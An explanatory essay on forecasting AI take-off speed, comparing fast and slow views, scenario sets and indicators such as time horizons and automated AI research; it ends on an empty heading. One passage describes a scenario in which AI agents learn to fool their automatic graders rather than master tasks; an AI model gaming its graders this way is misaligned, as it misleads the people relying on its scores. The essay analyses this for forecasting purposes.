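# Choosing indicators of AI progress when forecasters disagree about take-off speed

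## Take-off speed, scenarios and indicators

Take-off speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating all of it and surpassing humans. Cognitive work means anything people do with their brains or could do remotely. It includes all of a tax adviser's job and the part of a plumber's job spent working out what is wrong with a pipe. Forecasters distinguish take-off speed from timelines, which are about when advanced AI arrives. Two people can both expect AI to match human professionals in 2030, but one may expect machines far beyond any human by 2031 while the other expects offices and laboratories to still be reorganising in 2060.

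People with opposite views of take-off speed often accept the same data. Anyone who has to track AI and act on what they see, such as a government office, cannot wait for these people to agree. They have to choose indicators that would distinguish a fast take-off from a slow one while there is still time to respond.

Timelines and take-off speed tend to go together. Tom Davidson, in a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a reason. If AI that can do everything needs only a hundred times more computing than today's largest training run, the gap between partly and fully capable AI must be smaller than a hundredfold, and developers could cross much of it just by spending more. Short timelines therefore make a fast take-off more likely, though they do not guarantee one.

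### Where the clock starts and stops

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the older definition of take-off in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially every cognitive task. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, objects that both human-level AI and superintelligence are hard to define precisely.

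Davidson measures take-off from a much earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, to the point when it could readily automate 100 per cent. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counts a task as readily automatable if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging the work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies needed to replace the people now doing those tasks. Davidson admits that 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary. A one-off success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the economy. AI at his starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

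Davidson estimates the length of take-off in years by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it) developers need to train AI that can do everything than to train AI that can do a fifth of it. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, though anything from one factor of ten to eight seems plausible to him. In a simple version where only humans do the research, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half a factor of ten a year, so take-off lasts 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. A more careful version with human effort alone gives about 12 years. When AI does part of the research, that falls to about 5 years, and the median across simulations with varied inputs is about 3. Most of the speed in his best-guess case therefore comes from AI accelerating AI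 research, which is the mechanism that sceptics doubt.

Other forecasts measure take-off over a different period. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures it from the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Central estimate | Source |
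|---|---|---|---|
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 100% of those tasks | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| AI could readily automate 20% of tasks in software and hardware research | 100% of those tasks | 5 years | Open Philanthropy |
| AI matches human professionals at all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | Open Philanthropy |
| Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Kokotajlo and Lifland |

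Davidson's "3 years" and "under 1 year" cover consecutive periods in one forecast, so quoting either without its start and end points will seem to contradict him. His figure for research tasks is longer only because it is measured from an earlier starting point. He thinks AI may have automated most of AI research by the time it could do a fifth of the work in the wider economy.

Every row of the table measures a take-off in capabilities, or what AI could do. A take-off in impact is the growth of what AI actually does in the world, which also depends on what regulators allow and how soon firms rebuild their work around the technology. Davidson expects the take-off in impact to take longer. He guesses about ten years for AI to go from actually doing 20 per cent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 per cent, compared with his three years for capabilities, assuming the AI does what people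 intend. He is therefore wary of using national output as his yardstick, since capabilities could grow explosively while output barely moved. National output is easy to measure, though, and some forecasters define take-off by the growth of world output.

### The fast view and the slow view

Two publications from April 2025 set out the positions that now frame much of the argument. The first, AI 2027, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It is a scenario, meaning a causal story of how AI progress unfolds that is specific enough to imply what we should observe. AI 2027 predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It takes the fast view, expecting automated AI research to accelerate progress sharply, up to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and capabilities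 grow at a rapid, compounding rate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland base their forecast on a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of human-only progress in algorithms that a company achieves in one week with AI's help. They estimate it at 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for an AI that does the job of the best human researcher, and 250 for one vastly better than any researcher. They estimate that humans working alone would need about 19 years to get from AI that equals the best researcher to AI that is vastly better. With the multipliers, their median forecast for this step is four months, from July to November 2027.

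The forecast allows for bottlenecks. It assumes that a superhuman coder would make coding perhaps 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because teams would still have to wait for experiments and decide which to run next. It also acknowledges that the numbers rely on intuition. Even though it assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, its 80 per cent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

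The slow view is that bottlenecks will keep change gradual. Its main statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A "normal" technology can still have large effects, since the term also covers electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects over decades because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Researchers invent it, companies build products on it, people decide to use the products, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage can only move so fast. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious.

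The disagreement is about more than slow diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, contrasts "AI 2027", in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress comes from a messy exchange between research and real-world use. If they are right, slow adoption holds back capabilities as well as impact. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project denies both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

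Proponents of the slow view expect AI's impacts to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, though people often take the view to be a bet that AI will stop improving. They wrote that neither a disappointing model release nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about their view. They also do not think that AI improving its own design would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles they have in mind lie outside the AI system. However, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless some discontinuity intervenes, and names recursive self-improvement, AI repeatedly improving AI, as a possible cause. By November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were planning regular tests of how close AI has come to recursive self-improvement.

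### Why the argument has moved to take-off speed

Cotra recalls that a decade ago, people who debated the dangers of AI argued over whether human-level AI was a century away or might come within 20 years. Now even people who worry little about catastrophe say ten years, or five, or think it has already arrived. Cotra suspects that many of them expect a very slow take-off, in which human-level AI comes soon but takes a very long time to transform the world.

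In the full essay, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum from the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a yardstick for comparing these views. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, will those fields then make in each calendar year? Someone who expects a fast take-off thinks AI software will improve beyond recognition within months while physical technology hardly changes, and that centuries' worth of inventions will then arrive in months or less. Someone who expects what Cotra calls a slow take-off thinks the feedback loop also needs machines to take over the physical work behind AI. On this view, signs of acceleration in the physical world would come earlier, and the world would still become unrecognisable within a matter of years.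 Cotra thinks the sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to escape stagnation.

The word "slow" is misleading here because Cotra's slow take-off is far quicker than anything Narayanan and Kapoor foresee. Their slow view is much closer to the sceptics' position, which Cotra calls no take-off at all.

This measure matters for policy because a country with a six-month lead in AI could impose its will on the rest if that lead turned into a lead of centuries in weapons, but not if it only turned into slightly better batteries.

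Cotra presents all this as a suspicion, without survey evidence, and it depends on a loose definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both teams use a strict definition, under which AGI can do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and more cheaply. By that definition, Narayanan and Kapoor do not have short timelines. The disagreement therefore appears to be about take-off speed under the loose definition, but about timelines under the strict one. Cotra partly concedes this in a footnote, observing that people with the very shortest timelines tend to forecast a milder kind of AGI.

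Some current disputes are about both the speed of take-off and its date. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, who differed mainly over the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. A weaker form of Cotra's claim still holds, which is that the two camps are divided over how much follows, and how soon, once AI can do a great deal of skilled work.

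### What an indicator is

An indicator is a quantity or event that people can observe repeatedly for evidence of which scenario is under way. A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. For example, building permits lead the supply of new houses, and property tax receipts lag it. People agree on the order of events in housing but not in AI, so a measure that one forecaster considers a leading indicator may not predict anything under another's account of cause and effect.

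One frequently used indicator is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI Futures Project first based its forecasts of automated coding on time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The weakness of this method is that nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

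Suppose that over one year the best AI system's score on a coding benchmark, a fixed set of programming problems, rises from 40 to 95 per cent, while national output grows by 2 per cent, the same as the year before. Someone who expects a fast take-off watches the benchmark, because coding is an early step towards automated research. The unchanged growth in output does not reassure this person, since on the fast view the economy may show little until the explosion is well under way. Someone who expects a slow take-off watches output or, better, how firms organise their work. The high score does not alarm this person, because it belongs to the stage of invention, and products, adoption and reorganisation are still to come. Both end the year believing what they believed at the start, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

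In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that many companies had essentially reached the point where AI writes all their code, a milestone that many people a year earlier had expected to cause an explosion of software and make engineers obsolete. Teams now release software moderately faster, the benefit to users remains unclear, and firms still need engineers. By default, Narayanan expects the same in other work, including AI research. This outcome is evidence against the people who expected the explosion, but weaker evidence against Kokotajlo and Lifland, who calculate that a hundredfold gain in coding would produce only a fivefold gain in research. Whether AI can take over choosing and interpreting experiments is a harder test of their view.

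As of December 2026, the evidence on take-off speed is mixed. METR recently estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the METR report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think AI that could replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Yet when Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers outright. In a chart Anthropic published in September, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero. Narayanan takes that level to mean full autonomy on a task.

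## Writing rival scenarios and deriving what each would let us observe

The forecasters who watched a coding benchmark climb to 95 per cent kept their opinions because the result fit each of their accounts of the future. An observation can change people's minds only if their accounts make different predictions about it. To find such observations, an analyst writes each account as a chain of events, each causing the next, and looks for the steps where the chains differ.

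In both the fast and slow scenarios for automated research, AI writes most of the code at an AI company, and researchers set up experiments faster. In the fast scenario, AI then starts choosing which experiments to run, and chooses well. Algorithms improve sooner, the next model chooses better still, and the cycle shortens. In the slow scenario, people keep choosing the experiments, and a growing queue of them waits for computing power. Counting lines of AI-written code can't show which scenario is happening, because the two differ only from the choice of experiments onward.

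At that link the analyst asks what would look different, who would see it, and how soon. The company's staff would know within weeks whose ideas they were testing. A government with access to the company's records might know within months. Everyone else would have to infer it from how quickly better models came out, and even that evidence would be unreliable if the company kept its best model to itself.

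It also helps to ask what else could produce the same observation. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a measurable bet for each of five questions that separate short timelines from long ones. According to one bet, if the fastest training runs of mid-2027 take a quarter as long as equally large runs did eighteen months earlier, without finer chip manufacturing, that would be strong evidence that software alone can accelerate progress. A reader objected that companies could get the same result by building larger clusters. Four times as many chips finish the same job in roughly a quarter of the time, whether or not software alone can accelerate progress.

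The post also gives a rule for combining the answers, but the rule contradicts itself. Optimistic answers to three of the five questions give AGI in the late 2020s, and pessimistic answers to any two push it past 2040, so someone who is optimistic about three and pessimistic about two gets both dates. Counting answers is also the wrong way to assess a chain of steps, because if a necessary step fails, success at the others cannot make up for it.

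### Newman's two scenarios

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) sets out two scenarios for how soon AGI will arrive and what we would observe in each. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, published it in January 2025, soon after OpenAI had shown o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95 per cent of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. His scenarios are about timelines, but they differ largely in whether AI speeds up its own development, so they are also useful for forecasting take-off speed.

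The slow scenario is the slowest he could argue for, leaving aside catastrophes and deliberate pauses. Developers run short of good training data and have less reason to pay for larger models. Reasoning models keep setting records, but only on self-contained problems with clear right answers. Such problems are only part of anyone's job, so productivity rises modestly. Agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, lose track of longer tasks and fall for tricks. Fixing these problems takes breakthroughs as big as reasoning models, which happen once every few years. AI only doubles the speed of the people looking for them. Investors may spend less for a while. By 2035 AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but the world is otherwise recognisable.

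In the fast scenario, machine-generated data works well for training, so computing power can substitute for scarce data and researchers. AI tools first help the engineers who build the data and training systems, because that work suits AI best, and the gains compound. For a while, AI is superhuman at mathematics and code but poor at setting a research agenda. Human creativity is still a bottleneck, but the companies run so many experiments that they find the missing pieces by chance, including ways for AI to keep learning on the job and to handle messy problems that can't be separated from their real-world setting.

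Newman admitted that he had no clear idea how this last step could happen quickly. He included it because the scenario fails without it, so it is an obvious place to look for evidence. Even in the fast scenario, he struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. Getting from GPT-4 to o3 had taken about two years and one major breakthrough, and he thought AGI would need several more breakthroughs.

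Comparing the two chains gave him a list of things the public could watch for:

- Reasoning models keep improving, and their skill spreads from checkable problems to ones without a clear right answer.
- AI does work that does not fit in a chat window. His example was drafting a marketing campaign, which means digging through a firm's files for the product, the audience and the results of past campaigns.
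- AI makes fewer silly mistakes and becomes harder to trick.
- People use agents for tasks lasting hours, and find the wait and the cost worthwhile.
- Adoption spreads beyond the enthusiasts who rearrange their work to suit the AI.
- A model larger than its contemporaries improves on many fronts at once, preferably before the end of 2025.
- Capital spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
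- About one breakthrough a year arrives that matters as much as reasoning models did.

On a fast path he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and "more or less all of them in 2026".

He said the most important question was probably how far AI is accelerating AI research, but he left it off the list because he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see this. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also call this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They think outsiders working from indirect signals would judge it far less reliably than the companies could.

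One of Newman's readers described a scenario in which AI took over most of a research engineer's job, and a company's researchers got as much done as if they worked ten times faster. The reader thought this about 20 per cent likely by January 2027, but pointed out that, going by the published list, it would hardly change Newman's mind about whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

### How the list fared

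Opinion in the field is a poor guide to which scenario the evidence favors. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how belief in early AGI spread through the AI world at the start of 2025, declined in the second half of that year, and returned in early 2026. A list of indicators fixed in January 2025 would have stayed the same throughout.

Its clearest success is in mathematics. Newman named FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and thought another step forward in 2025 might bring scores above those of elite specialists. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated,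 meaning too easy to separate the best models.

Long tasks also count as a success, at least in software. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's finding that the time horizon of leading models, at a 50 per cent success rate, rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Programmers noticed the change. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the well-known coder Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025 but was calling them "alien tools" two months later. Capital spending counts as a success too. It more than doubled at the largest technology firms between 2023 and 2025 and has shown no sign of a retreat since.

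Results on untidy work are weaker. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that in 2025 expert graders judged AI output at least as good as a professional's 47.6 per cent of the time on tasks from 44 occupations. Yet the test-makers had specified those tasks precisely, which removes much of the difficulty that Newman had in mind. When Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research, which nobody had specified in that way, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Wiblin said in July 2026 that complex real-world tasks were still among the key gaps. Continual learning, one of the breakthroughs Newman most wanted to see, had not arrived by January 2026. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported that month that AI systems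 had no way to build up skills over time as people do.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than early adopters alone. But Newman's test was stricter, because he wanted to see AI step into a job and adapt to it as a new hire would, and we can't judge that from the number of users.

The other entries were too vague to score. Newman set no threshold for silly mistakes. Companies seldom publish the size of their models, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a broad improvement came from a larger model. He also allowed that ordinary improvement might cross some hidden threshold and have the same effect as a breakthrough, so almost any year of good progress could qualify.

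Anyone scoring such an entry should at least state which reading they used. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the forecasts of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, does this for a claim that holds up if it means only that the very best models stay proprietary. The scorer marks the claim down on a broader reading, explains that Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on that reading, and invites disagreement.

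| Newman's indicator | By December 2026 | What his slow scenario led one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard benchmarks fall | Yes | The same |
| Reasoning spreads to problems without clear answers | Partly | No |
| Agents do tasks lasting hours | Yes, in software | Mostly poor results, even past 2030 |
| Adoption beyond early users | Wide use, but no proof of a new hire's flexibility | Wide but uneven use |
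| Capital spending grows geometrically | Yes | Slower growth, perhaps a pullback |
| AI becomes robust | Too vague | Continued trouble |
| A larger model improves on many fronts | Too vague | A modest advance |
| One breakthrough a year | Too vague | One every few years |

The most spectacular result on the list does little to separate the scenarios, because Newman's slow scenario explicitly includes increasingly impressive results on FrontierMath. The long software tasks are stronger evidence against the slow scenario, in which problems that take people more than a few hours are especially hard for AI. The test for the fast scenario has not been met either, since it requires "more or less all" of the indicators to appear, though Newman said that AI's superhuman strengths might make up for one or two failings.

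METR has partly revealed the indicator Newman expected to stay hidden, by estimating that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. Newman's slow scenario also has a factor of two, but it applies to researchers' output rather than to progress itself, which also depends on computing power. Doubling the rate of progress should therefore take more than a doubling of researchers' output. If METR is right, AI is already doing more for research than the slow scenario has it doing by 2035.

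### Four ways that automated research could go

Two scenarios are often too few, because the same pace of progress can have different causes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI research automation in July 2025. In the workshop report, Toner and colleagues describe four dynamics that might be at work, each to a different degree.

The easiest to put into numbers is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about systems with several possible bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent writing code and running experiments and 50 spent deciding what to try and what the results mean. AI makes the first half ten times faster. The project now takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, so the speed-up is 1.8. If AI makes the first half a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 50 days, and the speed-up stays just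 below 2. In general, if AI handles a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

and however large *s* becomes, the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). In the Amdahl's law dynamic some tasks, such as inventing whole research programmes or operating data centres, stay with people. Progress continues at a manageable pace, and people remain closely involved.

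The same formula applies in an explosion, but *p* keeps rising. The maximum speed-up is 2 times when AI does half the work, 10 times when it does 90 per cent and 100 times when it does 99 per cent. Early automation speeds up the research that automates the next task, so no bottleneck lasts long. The speed-up over human-only research grows from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold, a hundredfold and then a thousandfold, while human involvement falls towards zero. Both camps can therefore accept Amdahl's law but disagree about whether humans will keep doing the last few tasks for long.

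Two readers argued over this beneath Newman's post. One said that tricks that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so most of the insight comes from full-scale runs, which are limited by computing power and the judgement of senior researchers. This reader thought faster engineers might double the output of research labour but could not multiply it by ten. The other replied that engineering is most of the labour, and that fast engineers also make each experiment use less computing power. A company could test these views by giving some teams far more AI engineering help but no extra chips.

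In a fizzle, AI takes over more and more of the research, as in an explosion, but the research yields too little to keep the loop going. Suppose the first round of AI-led work makes AI 50 per cent better at research, the second 25 per cent, the third 12.5 per cent, and so on. AI's research ability never gets past about 2.4 times its starting level, however many rounds follow. If every round instead brought a 50 per cent improvement, ten rounds would multiply that ability by about 58. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once.

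In the last dynamic, the expanding pie, the list of tasks grows. AI cuts the 50 days of coding to 5, but further progress then requires work that researchers never used to do, such as designing training environments or checking the output of a thousand agents. AI cannot yet do this new work, so people spend their time on it and remain central to progress, even though that progress may be very rapid.

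| Dynamic | Human research tasks | Pace of progress | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Shrink towards none | Accelerates again and again | Researchers lose their role, perhaps before payrolls show it |
| Fizzle | Shrink | Levels off fairly early | Fewer researchers, without lasting acceleration |
| Amdahl's law | The same hard core remains | Moderate, and held back by that core | Fewer engineers, but continued demand for people who do the core tasks |
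| Expanding pie | Old ones go and new kinds appear | Possibly very rapid | Steady or growing, with changing job descriptions |

The staffing column is inferred from the mechanisms. Hiring would be a slow signal in the case that matters most, when AI takes over research quickly. Toner and colleagues warn that companies might then sideline their researchers before hiring and firing changed. If the change were more gradual, staffing could be informative. For example, a company that laid off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists would be showing which work it expected to automate soon.

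The tasks people still do distinguish these scenarios better than the pace of progress does. Pace alone is not enough, because a company progressing at twice its old rate might be at the start of an explosion, near the top of a fizzle, in the middle of an expanding pie, or at the ceiling that Amdahl's law sets when AI does half the work. If this year's human tasks are last year's with a few removed, an explosion and a fizzle are both possible. If people have kept the same few tasks for several years, that favours Amdahl's law, and if the tasks are new, that favours the expanding pie. Company managers could easily keep a record of these tasks, while outsiders would have to ask for it. Even a good record may not settle the disagreement, since the workshop found that each side can explain away contrary evidence.

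### Scenario sets that differ in speed

Governments often prefer to start from scenarios written by others. Hobbs and colleagues offer four for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities. They also attach numbers, which makes the scenarios easy to monitor. By mid-2030, the time horizon for software engineering at a 50 per cent success rate is 4 hours if progress stalls (assuming a plateau at twice the then-current horizon), 2 days if it slows (assuming each doubling takes 30 per cent longer) and 24 days if it continues on the current trend.

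The OECD published the paper in February 2026, using information up to October 2025. According to figures the Government Office for Science quotes, the best models had already reached 12 hours by February, three times the stall scenario's value for 2030. This rules out an early plateau in software tasks, but we can't tell from it why progress continued or what might stop it next.

The main weakness of scenarios that differ only in speed is that each one combines causes with different early signs. The OECD paper discusses causes but lists several for each scenario. Progress might stall because current training methods reach a ceiling, because investors leave, because the public grows wary, or because government action slows it, deliberately or not. Investors could leave while models were still improving, and, as the paper notes, a technical ceiling could appear while investment was still high.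 When all four causes are grouped under "progress stalls", forecasters can watch only the speed, which changes after its causes do.

The paper's variants are more useful for this purpose. In one, "Forgetful AI", progress continues in most respects but learning and memory lag. In another, "AI as a Narrow Tool", AI gets better at coding and mathematics, but the skill does not carry over to other work. Each implies a pattern of successes and failures that a good test could detect.

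The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), uses three scenarios for 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* describes a rapid scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In its slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative.

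The institute asked experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match. The first announcement mistakenly reported the average expert's answers as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress; Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected wording. An expert who was certain of the outcome, but thought it would fall on the border between two scenarios, might answer 50 per cent for each. A reader could easily mistake this forecast of disagreement among the panel for uncertainty about AI progress.

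The bundling is also a problem because software, science, medicine and literature need not advance together, and progress over the past two years suggests they will not. A panellist in 2030 might face a world with superhuman programmers and no new cancer cures, and would have to decide which part of the description counts for more. Because panellists choose only the closest match, "rapid" also has to cover anything faster than its description, including superintelligence. We therefore learn little from the answers about the part of the range where the fast and slow views differ most.

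The panel's narrower questions are much easier to score. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). Mathematicians dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves, but substantial help is enough for the question, so it resolved about fourteen years before its deadline. The panel paper can also help with writing better scenarios, because the researchers searched 1.7 million words of the panel's written reasoning for the mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts.

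Some scenario sets vary more than the speed of AI progress. The Government Office for Science began in 2023 with five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Combining two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. Its analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty. AI progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but in "Open Frontier" wide adoption still causes considerable disruption and security measures struggle to contain the harm. This contrast helps planners prepare for different consequences at the same speed. It is less useful for learning why AI research is speeding up or slowing down, and progress takes off in only one of the set's scenarios.

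In the "Plateau" scenario of Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, developers run short of data, and agents learn to fool their automatic graders instead of mastering their tasks. From this mechanism, an analyst can predict that the graders' scores would rise while people reviewing the same work saw little improvement. The scenario also has US investment stalling around 2026. That has not happened, which counts against this scenario, but other routes to a plateau remain possible.

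A team whose scenarios differ only in speed can repair the set by splitting them by cause. "Progress slows" could become two scenarios. In one, investors lose patience and spending falls first, while the list of tasks that researchers still do themselves keeps shrinking for a while because the technology still works. In the other, AI cannot learn to choose good experiments, so the same few tasks stay on the list year after year, even though spending holds up at first and AI does more and more of the engineering. Both might show the same time horizon by 2030, but someone watching budgets and task lists could tell them apart well before then.

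## How forecasters can agree about a trend and disagree about what follows

Forecasters with rival views can accept every point on a time horizon chart and still expect very different things of the next decade, because different causes can produce the same time horizons for years. To find where they differ, an analyst has to ask each forecaster how they would extend the line and what they think it measures.

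### Two curves through the same points

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour today. One forecaster thinks the horizon doubles every four months. Another thinks the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the first three take 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months. Three doublings bring the horizon to eight hours, which the first forecaster expects after 12 months and the second after about 10.8. Time horizons are rough measurements, and a different choice of test tasks could hide a gap that small.

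The second forecaster's doublings shrink so quickly that any number of them fit into a limited time. The first *n* doublings take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

and this total stays below 40 however large *n* becomes. By month 40 the steady trend has doubled ten times, while the accelerating one has diverged, meaning that it has grown past any finite value.

| Month | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
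|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | About 10 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | About 415 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | About 3.8 million hours |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | No finite value |

An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI system succeeds half the time on tasks of any length, which is conceivable if it catches and repairs its own mistakes as a competent team does. Someone who takes the slow view can answer that a shortage of chips or training data will slow the growth long before month 40. The first year's data can't refute either view. If measurement error hides any gap between the curves smaller than a factor of two, the two sides can't settle the argument until about month 17, only 23 months before the second curve reaches infinity.

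The end date is also very sensitive to the rate of shrinkage. If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the last, the third doubling ends in month 11.4 and the curve diverges in month 80. At 15 per cent, the third doubling ends in month 10.3 and the curve diverges in month 27. A difference of about one month in the early data moves the end date by more than four years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that current forecasts are similarly sensitive, and concludes that a plan is bad if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027, or on their not happening then.

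The choice of curve hardly matters to someone who only needs to prepare for a 40-hour horizon, but it does matter for planning the years after that. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. One, who worked at a leading AI company, planned on a doubling every four months and said that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away and that "you can put it on a calendar". Five steady doublings take 20 months, which gives spring 2027. With the shrinking doublings they take 16.4 months, which gives roughly the start of 2027.

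Progress was faster than both curves implied. The researcher's figures imply a horizon of about three and a half hours in February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours for leading models. This doesn't establish the shape of the curve, because a steady trend with a shorter doubling time would also fit. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that people still disagreed strongly about how far the time-horizon trend should outpace an exponential as effective compute grows, and that this disagreement could lead to "vastly different predictions".

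People who share the fast view also extrapolate differently. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. An exponential curve fitted to people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic, gave a median of February 2027. These forecasters agree about the mechanism and use overlapping evidence, but their dates span well over a year.

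METR's estimate is compatible with both views. Cotra says a simple extrapolation from it implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A reader who thinks AI has given research a one-off boost can accept the estimate and reject that conclusion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two lessons that people tend to treat as one. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. So someone who says the METR report "shortened my timelines" could still expect either a fast or a slow take-off.

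### One score, two meanings

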